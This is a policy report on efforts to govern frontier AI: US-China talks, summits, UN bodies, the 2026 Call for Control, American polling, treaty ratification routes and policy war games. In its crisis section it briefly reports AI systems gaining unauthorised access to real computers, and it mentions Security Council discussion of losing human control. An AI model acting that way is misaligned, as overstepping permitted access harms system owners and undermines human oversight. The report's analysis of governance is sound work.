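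Chinese commentators were more optimistic but also wanted to see results. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Trump's approach to China hadn't changed after his party's setbacks in the midterm elections, and that officials should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the chip controls, the unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as threats to the détente. The two governments promised in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but China's Foreign Ministry gave no details or timetable.

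As of early December 2026, Trump and Xi were expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami later that month. A joint text on military AI would show that Beijing accepts Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding, and an agreed threshold for reporting incidents would establish when to use the warning channel.

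## What wider groups of states have agreed

Most governments have no part in the talks between Trump and Xi. They have worked instead through larger meetings, which American and Chinese officials usually attend. Since 2023 they have held four AI summits, negotiated a treaty and set up two bodies at the United Nations. Nearly all the results are declarations, the first step of commitment, and none limits the development of frontier AI or its transfer.

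### Four summits

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised further research and meetings.

In Seoul six months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. China took part but didn't sign. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold. Their promise is the closest the summits have come to a limit on development, but each company sets its own thresholds and no outsider can enforce them.

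The Paris summit of February 2025 gave more attention to opportunity and inclusion. About 60 countries, including China, signed its statement, but the United States and Britain declined, and their complaints were nearly opposite. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

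In New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a declaration about wider access to AI and a set of voluntary projects. At the same summit the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, so the Americans evidently didn't think their endorsement committed them to much. The Bletchley and New Delhi texts are the only ones that both leading countries, the United States and China, have accepted, and neither required them to change anything at home.

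### A treaty and two UN bodies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written the only treaty in this group. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. By the end of 2025 it had none, so it is on the second step, signature.

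Even in force, the convention would do little about frontier AI. It commits parties to ensuring that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, and national defence is outside its scope. It also largely exempts research and development on systems not yet in use, which is the stage that a cap on training would regulate.

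The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 and limited both to non-military AI. It approved the 40 experts on one of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel's first thematic brief, published in September 2026, described the attack on Hugging Face. The panel can publish such findings but can't require companies or governments to act on them.

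The first annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought all 193 UN members together with companies, researchers and campaigners, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Its main product was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes as a way to connect existing initiatives and help governments assess evidence without creating a supranational regulator. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

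These terms were modest by design. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) noted before the UN's new bodies began work that they "do not aim to enforce a universal approach". Stronger terms would probably have left the bodies with fewer members, and the United States opposed them even without such terms. The day before the Dialogue's formal launch in September 2025, American diplomats publicly opposed all multilateral governance of AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

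The technical work in Geneva may prove more useful than the speeches. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI* reports that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is turning its 2025 standard for comparing large AI models into a shared testing system. Rival governments would need common tests before they could agree that a model had exceeded a limit, though someone would still have to persuade them to set one.

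### September 2026 at the United Nations

On 21 September Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. It had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Some reports say 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates signed, but the United States, China, Britain and France had not done so at the launch. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission.

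The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

That last request comes closer to an AI nonproliferation agreement than anything in the summit texts, because it includes verification and thresholds. But crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, not a halt, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text doesn't define any thresholds. The demand for mandatory tests is also oddly directed at companies, which can't impose tests on their competitors, when the governments that signed could require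 them by law.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA inside the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN label. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the idea, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report on the interview.

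Two days later France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened a meeting on AI and international security. The Council had met formally on AI three times since 2023, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. Bengio told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent".

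Amodei's proposals were more specific than most. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he wanted evaluation methods that keep pace with AI, common standards for testing models, and "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already promised not to develop such weapons by any means, so such a ban would add little to their obligations unless it also specified which models developers must restrict.

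The governments answered as follows:

- France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that the speed at which developers build new capabilities must match people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua also reports that he wanted shared rules and stronger safeguards within the UN.
- Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public couldn't be left to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).
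- Kratsios, for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structures".
- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and attacked "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological edge, as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes him.
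- Russia's deputy ambassador accepted that humans must control AI but said that each state should decide on the controls for itself.

None of these five asked for a binding cap on training or abilities. Barrot came closest, since a rule that capabilities may grow only as fast as people can control them would sometimes mean stopping. He didn't say who would decide when to stop. At a forum in New York that month, several ministers did call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but such a treaty would restrict how AI is used without limiting its development.

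The UN Security Council can bind every member state without asking each to ratify anything. It used this power in 2004 to pass Resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could oblige states to protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and the permanent members would give up little by passing it. A broader resolution would be very unlikely to pass, because any of the five permanent members can veto it and the United States has ruled out global controls. Even a rule against publishing such weights would meet resistance, since China promotes open-source AI and the White House supports open weights.

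The Council discussed technology again on 24 November. UN secretary-general António Guterres told it that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, asked for "measures of restraint" in military AI and a rule against using AI to target nuclear command systems. Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) reports that Pakistan also wanted developing countries to help shape the technology.

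The number in the fifth column below is the step of commitment that each result reaches.

| Forum | Date | Participants | Text | Binding? | Limit on development or transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | No (1) | None |
| Seoul summit | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but didn't sign | Ministers' statement on risk thresholds | No (1) | None for states; 16 companies promised to stop at thresholds of their own |
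| Council of Europe convention | Open since September 2024 | The US, Britain, the EU, Canada, Japan and others; not China | Treaty on AI and human rights | Once in force (2) | None; research largely exempt |
| Paris summit | February 2025 | About 60 countries; the US and Britain declined | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | No (1) | None |
| New Delhi summit | February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Declaration on access and voluntary projects | No (1) | None |
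| UN Global Dialogue | July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members | Proposal to connect existing initiatives | No (1 at most) | None |
| Call for Control | September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Request for tests, incident reports and perhaps an institution | No (1) | None; crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting |
| Security Council briefing | September 2026 | Council members, three companies and the scientific panel | Speeches | No (none) | None |

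### What the other states could do

Countries other than the United States and China have only 18% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate, and some of that belongs to American companies. If all these countries capped their training runs, the caps would cover hardly any frontier training. They can influence development only through what the United States and China need from them, mainly customers and parts of the chip supply.

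The EU already uses access to its market to regulate AI developers. Its AI Act applies to any company that sells models in Europe, wherever it trains them. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's ceiling, poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model and report serious incidents. The Act is domestic law, the fourth step of commitment, which the EU reached without a treaty. It doesn't forbid training such models, and a developer could avoid its requirements by keeping a model out of Europe while using it in its own research.

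Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, wants each country to go further by licensing frontier development, halting work on AI that improves itself, and shutting companies out of its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. A small country that did this alone would mostly deprive its own citizens of AI, but twenty acting together would cost the companies serious revenue, particularly if the group included Germany, Canada and Australia.

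A smaller group of countries has more power because it controls the supply of chips. This group would include Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands (home of ASML) and Germany, which supplies the mirrors in ASML's machines. These countries could withhold new machines and chips, as well as the engineers and spare parts that existing factories depend on. That would slow the growth of computing power for everyone. The Dutch and German leaders signed the September call.

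It is hard to imagine the coalition threatening an embargo. ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, which Washington has used to influence where the company may sell. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. The United States has also been organising suppliers around itself through Pax Silica, an initiative that *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes as an exchange of economic benefits. An embargo would also hurt the coalition's own companies.

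A condition of sale would cost much less than an embargo. The countries with chip factories could record each finished chip and its first buyer, and agree to supply only buyers who report resales. That would give a later treaty the register it needs without requiring American or Chinese laboratories to admit inspectors. But the register would omit Chinese-made chips, as the records produced under American export rules do, and it would have to cover American buyers equally to be acceptable to China.

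A treaty could begin without the two leaders, the United States and China. Founding members could train inspectors at their own data centres, agree on tests, and have a text ready for when either leader wanted a treaty. In the model by Aarne and Petrie, a state with almost no chance of winning gives up almost nothing by joining, so membership should be easy to justify at home. But for the same reason, its restraint gives the leaders little incentive to follow.

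Earlier treaties that started this way had mixed results. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect in 2005 without the United States and with no targets for China, and global emissions kept rising. The 1997 landmine treaty did better. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but most of the world gave up landmines, and for many years even some countries outside the treaty used them less. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the September call, left the landmine treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they saw Russia as a threat and it had never joined. States near a great power may likewise leave an AI treaty if they no longer feel safe without what it forbids.

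Middle powers, countries with some influence but much less than the top two, also want access to frontier technology. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that fear of missing out has made them less keen on strict rules. A government that is asking Nvidia for chips and OpenAI for a data centre has little leverage over either company.

### Would limits freeze the present order?

Many governments outside the leading group suspect that nonproliferation would make their disadvantage permanent. China's Fu Cong told the Security Council that AI "should not become rich countries' and rich people's game". China has an interest in saying so, because American transfer limits are aimed at it, but poorer countries have the same complaint. A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries were in none of the major AI governance initiatives and only seven, all developed, were in every one, according to UN DESA's *UN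 Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*.

The objection is strongest against transfer limits. If the chip-making countries agreed to restrict sales, countries that already have computing power would keep it, and latecomers would need permission to catch up. India refused to join the NPT because it considered the treaty's two classes of members unjust, and then built a bomb. Under MIRI's draft, poorer countries would also be inspected by a body in which the United States and China hold the vetoes, to contain a danger that neither they nor their companies created.

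Supporters of limits can answer that a development limit stops the leaders first and lets followers catch up to it. They can add that the present course is unequal, since a few companies in two countries are deciding how much risk everyone else will run. If superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, a country with no AI laboratory faces the full danger and has no control over it.

This reply works if every country really is below the ceiling, but it doesn't settle the complaint, because both draft agreements limit transfers as well as development. Existing chips would mostly stay where they are. The drafters would have to offer outsiders something definite, such as a fixed share of computing power for permitted uses and a vote on changing the limits. The NPT's promise of disarmament has no deadline, and governments that remember this may want the benefits to start at the same time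 as the restrictions. The leaders behind the September call seem aware of the problem, since they ask for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the think tank Chatham House in March 2026, argued that better summits wouldn't bring binding coordination. In their view, the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty, China can't accept outside access to model weights and training, and other countries lack the money and expertise to supervise anyone. They argued that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. They recommended that governments prepare treaty texts, emergency powers and contacts between experts before one happens, because the chance to use them will be short.

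On this account, whether a crisis leads to effective rules depends on whether people see it as a shared threat, whether someone's authority to respond is accepted, whether institutions already exist to coordinate the response, and whether the main players' interests align. Chatham House adds that crises usually activate existing mechanisms rather than create new ones.

The intrusions at Hugging Face and in Australia over the following months were a partial test. Neither was a disaster, but attention to AI rose sharply. In September, 128 of 194 speakers in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The September call cites AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real computers, so the incidents helped to shape at least that text.

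The summer's events did not meet most of the four conditions. Bengio described an unprecedented threat, while Delangue, whose company had been attacked, told the Council that "fear-based narratives" were a bad basis for decisions. The UN had a scientific panel ready to report on the attack, but the American government didn't accept the UN's authority to respond. American and Chinese interests aligned only enough for a warning channel.

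The results fit the Chatham House argument that governments won't agree to binding limits without a severe crisis, since there have been no binding limits and no severe crisis. They don't confirm it, because we would see the same results if governments would refuse limits whatever happened. Governments can evidently start talking without a shock, which is some evidence against the argument, at least for weaker commitments. Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk before the attack on Hugging Face, and the Geneva meeting had been scheduled since 2025.

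A crisis doesn't necessarily lead to limits either. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, one of the paper's examples, governments adopted two binding conventions by September. One required states to notify others of a nuclear accident, and the other arranged help after one. Neither restricted reactors, and a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in 1994. The quick response to the 2026 incidents was a channel for reporting them, which serves much the same purpose as the notification convention. After COVID-19, governments took until 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and the United States stayed out of it.

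Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) prefer to strengthen the existing weak institutions and coordinate them better, so that small reforms reinforce each other. This is compatible with preparing for a crisis, since both approaches need working institutions. The two approaches differ on how much governments can achieve before a crisis. Since 2023, institution-building has produced meetings, a scientific panel and early work on common tests, but no limits on AI.

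Campaigners such as Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urge governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. If loss of control is the main danger, the first event large enough to end the deadlock might be too large to recover from. A large accident could also make an agreement harder to reach if the country it harmed mistook it for an attack and sped up its own programme. Critics of the September call, however, doubt that a world treaty is the fastest remedy. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, the head of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch says that negotiating one would take years while companies carried on, and that Europe and the United States could already use their existing laws against them.

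## Polls, legislatures and simulation exercises: would support at home last?

An agreement that takes years to negotiate and should then last a decade or more has to survive several American elections and perhaps a change of leader in China. Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI development to slow down. But pollsters have mostly asked about domestic rules, so the polls give only indirect evidence of how voters would see a treaty like MIRI's draft.

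### What Americans say about limits

The AI Policy Institute, an American group that does research and polling on advanced AI, asked one of the more direct questions in June 2026. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people volunteer to join, and the full wording is in its *AI Toplines* (2026). The question described a proposal to work with other countries on "shared safety standards for the most advanced AI systems", much like agreements on nuclear technology or aviation. Respondents read supporters' argument that AI risks cross borders, and opponents' argument that foreign governments would gain influence over American companies while China carried on without restrictions. Overall, 55% supported the idea, 26% opposed it and 19% weren't sure.

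Support for shared standards isn't evidence of support for a treaty with Beijing, because such standards are much milder than a cap on training and the supporters' case included coordinating with allies. The same voters liked transfer limits better, with 64% backing restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16% opposing them. The difference was large among Republicans, of whom 72% backed export controls and 49% backed shared standards. An American president would therefore find it easier to win voters' support for export controls, the kind of limit China likes least, than for shared standards.

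In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" control over them. People tend to agree with a statement presented without a counterargument, and this one didn't specify who would judge the demonstration or what would happen if a foreign company went ahead.

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters compared the same temporary ban first with no regulation and then with mandatory safeguards. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave American adults a choice of four speeds of development. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, gives the full results. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) summarises a survey by the British firm Public First for Politico,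 which asked about a pause. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* set caution against competition with China.

| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| The same | The same | The same ban, or mandatory safeguards | 21% to 66% |
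| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up | 30%, 47%, 14%, 5% |
| Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause to reduce the risks, or continue | 48% to 31%, with 22% unsure |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |

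The ban lost 42 points when the alternative was safeguards instead of no regulation. The AI Policy Institute interprets its first result more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition, which seems right. Stopping AI also gets less support when people can choose a slowdown instead. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, found that 64% of American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. That is more than twice the share that chose to stop in Quinnipiac's four-way question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

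### When slowing down might mean falling behind

The Fox News question made caution easy to choose because it omitted the risk that a careful country might lose its lead. In April 2026, Change Research made that risk more explicit by asking 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and a lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose the rules, even if China might then take the lead. Politico's results were less encouraging for supporters of limits. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind.

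Voters may well accept rules for companies more readily than a slower pace for the whole country. Neither result shows much about how voters would react if China signed an agreement and then cheated. Cheating would test support more severely, because voters would have given something up in exchange for a promise that China then broke.

Polls also differ on how much Americans care about winning, largely because they use different scales. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Quinnipiac found that 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle's *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 adults in which 72% rated American leadership at least six out of ten. When Quinnipiac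 asked people to rank the two goals, 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half say the same of competing with China.

Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI and only 12% think the United States is. A voter who thinks China is ahead could see a mutual cap as locking in that lead, whatever the figures on computing power show.

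Many people want limits on AI for reasons that an agreement on superintelligence wouldn't address. In an October poll covered by The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% of many jobs being lost, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Quinnipiac found more concern about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). A treaty that capped training but left today's models in use would do little for people who fear losing their jobs to those models.

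Voters also don't rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). A senator can safely ignore an opinion that most constituents hold if few of them vote on it. The opinion looks fairly stable. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of respondents in February and March, and 68% in June and July, thought there was too little regulation of AI. But respondents were not yet having to give anything up for limits on AI.

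It is also unclear whom Americans would trust to run one. In the RAND survey, respondents said whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, and the most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked a kind of organisation, more than half chose a multinational or a public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some who chose it may have distrusted every option.

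### Opinion in China and elsewhere

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 adults to choose between pairs of invented proposals. The adults lived in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the two leaders in AI, China and the United States. The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Proposals that favoured safety were chosen 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation, about four times the advantage of international over national rules.

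Respondents in five countries preferred international rules to national ones, Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Public support for international over national rules was therefore weakest in the two countries that would have to agree first. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so people might answer differently about limits on AI training. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, where other countries' choices matter most.

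Chinese people are much more positive about AI in general than Americans are. Asterisk (2026) cites Stanford's finding that more than 85% of Chinese respondents think AI does more good than harm, compared with under 45% of Americans. But it warns that optimism and fear can look the same among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. In a University College London survey covered by South China Morning Post (2026), under 10% of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make jobs harder to find.

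Future officials may think differently from the general public. The Jamestown Foundation published a survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, many of whose graduates become influential. About 61% thought AI wouldn't be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. But the respondents were students rather than officials, and people in China may be careful about what they tell a pollster. Even an accurate survey would reveal little about what Beijing will do, because Chinese leaders don't need voters' support to join or leave an agreement.

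### How an American promise becomes binding

A president can bring the United States into an international agreement in several ways, and the easier ways mostly give less durable results.

| Route | Who must agree | Precedent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved by 74 votes to 26 in 1997 | 34 senators can block it |
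| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority in each house | The 1972 interim agreement on long-range missiles | In the Senate, opponents can usually force its supporters to find 60 votes |
| Executive agreement | The president alone | American acceptance of the Paris climate agreement in 2016 | The next president can drop it |

The Senate doesn't always follow the president. In 1999 it rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, and many opponents said inspectors couldn't reliably detect small explosions. An AI treaty would face a similar complaint about small data centres. The Senate approved New START by 71 to 26 in 2010, but only after President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. A president who wanted an AI treaty might likewise have to offer senators something in return, perhaps money for chip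 factories or military technology.

An executive agreement would be much quicker, and is the natural form for the direct deal between presidents that Jeremie Harris expects after an accident. But it would usually give the president no new power over American companies, so he would have to rely on existing laws, such as export controls. A 1961 law also forbids the president to limit the country's armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. It is unclear whether a cap on commercial training runs would count as such a limit.

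Even Senate approval offers limited protection, since George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty without asking the Senate. A domestic law is harder to undo because Congress has to repeal it, although a hostile president can enforce it weakly. Congress can also try to restrict withdrawal, as it did in a 2023 law that bars a president from taking the United States out of NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. An AI agreement could come with a similar restriction, but no court has yet tested the one on NATO.

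The nearest thing to an American law on superintelligence is a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, says the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. This would put domestic law before any treaty, the order that Kokotajlo now favours. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That threshold is far below the usual one, and opponents could argue that it covers models already on sale.

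Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of likely voters supported the proposal in a Data for Progress poll. Politicians are more cautious. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that likely Democratic candidates for president in 2028 mostly avoided saying whether they would support a pause. China therefore can't tell whether Trump's successor, even a Democrat, would keep an executive agreement Trump made.

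### What the midterms changed

Republican setbacks in the November 2026 elections did little to bring a binding limit closer. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and no party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so it still needs support from both parties. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. Bills that haven't passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

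The results didn't show what voters thought of AI either. Days before the vote, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But many of the local campaigns were about data centres and electricity bills, so a candidate who won by opposing a data centre has made no promise about a treaty with China.

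The campaign showed that there are limits to what the industry's money can achieve. Leading the Future, a political fund modelled on one that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024, says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million. HR NEWS, drawing on an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two biggest AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, once they saw how the public felt. The networks helped to defeat one of their targets, and supporters of tougher rules had wealthy donors too. However, opponents need to win over only 34 senators to block a treaty, which is much easier than electing a friendly Congress.

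### What outsiders can see in Beijing

In China the government negotiates treaties and the Standing Committee of the national legislature approves the important ones, but the Communist Party's leaders make the real decision in private, so outsiders learn the result but little about the debate behind it. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 but still hasn't ratified it. Foreign observers can't be sure whether its generals object or its leaders are waiting for the United States, which hasn't ratified it either.

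Institutions and state media provide some clues about support in China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes grew out of years of work by influential experts, beginning with a few worried scientists in the late 2010s. In February 2026, China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, by a commentator from the Communist Party's main newspaper. The headline recommended going slowly. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements, including a warning that AI could eventually cause human extinction.

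Such articles suggest that Chinese experts are allowed to argue publicly for caution, which matters in a country with censorship. They are weak evidence of what Xi would sign, and MIRI, which wants a treaty, has a reason to look for encouraging statements. A Chinese promise wouldn't have to survive an election, but Beijing could also abandon its promise with less public warning than Washington could.

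### Companies that ask for a slowdown

In January 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to Finke. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July. In September, after current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed that the pace should be controlled.

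These calls help a government that wants limits, because opponents can't easily claim that only outsiders and pessimists want limits. But the calls are conditional, because a company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals. Anthropic promised to act alone only on the evaluators. Leading companies, like leading states, may also prefer a slowdown that preserves their lead. A treaty that treated all companies alike would show how many of their calls were sincere.

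On 29 September Trump reached an accord at the White House with technology companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. About twenty senior executives agreed to it, according to El Balad. The companies promised internal controls and independent audits, but the accord is voluntary and created no new federal rules. It might help a later agreement by training auditors and getting companies used to admitting them. It could also weaken the case for a law by creating the impression that the companies are already managing the problem. The public may doubt this, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

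### Exercises in which people play governments

Polls don't show how leaders would behave under pressure, so some researchers run games in which people play leaders. The best known is Intelligence Rising. Teams act as governments and AI companies over several rounds, each representing a few years. They choose what to research and which policies to pursue, openly or in secret, and facilitators decide the results, partly by rolling dice. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what facilitators had noticed in 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Races, cyberattacks and unexpected crises repeatedly changed the course of a game, and good endings mostly required rivals to cooperate.

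Those are patterns that facilitators remember, so they don't amount to a success rate. A success rate would also be hard to interpret, because the game's designers decide how likely a race is to end in catastrophe and how easily one side can catch the other cheating. In the formal models, those two numbers largely determine whether a state joins. If players sign a treaty in a game where racing is dangerous and cheating is easy to detect, their choice partly reflects the designers' assumptions. Running the same game many times and changing only the chance of detection would be more informative.

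The choice of players also affects the results. People who volunteer for an AI exercise are probably more worried about AI than the average minister, and they risk nothing by signing a treaty. Three players can agree in an afternoon to a treaty that would need 67 votes in the US Senate if all 100 senators voted. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while writing *AI 2027*, so its ideas about how leaders react to a crisis come partly from such players.

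The organisers of a military game can greatly influence its result. In an American exercise in 2002, a retired general playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next.

Games are better at exposing gaps in a plan. A team that has signed a treaty must soon decide who inspects a suspicious data centre, or whether to resume development when a rival says its violation was an accident. Real governments may still ignore the lesson. In 1964 senior American officials played war games about Vietnam in which bombing the North failed to end the war, and the United States began a sustained bombing campaign the following year.
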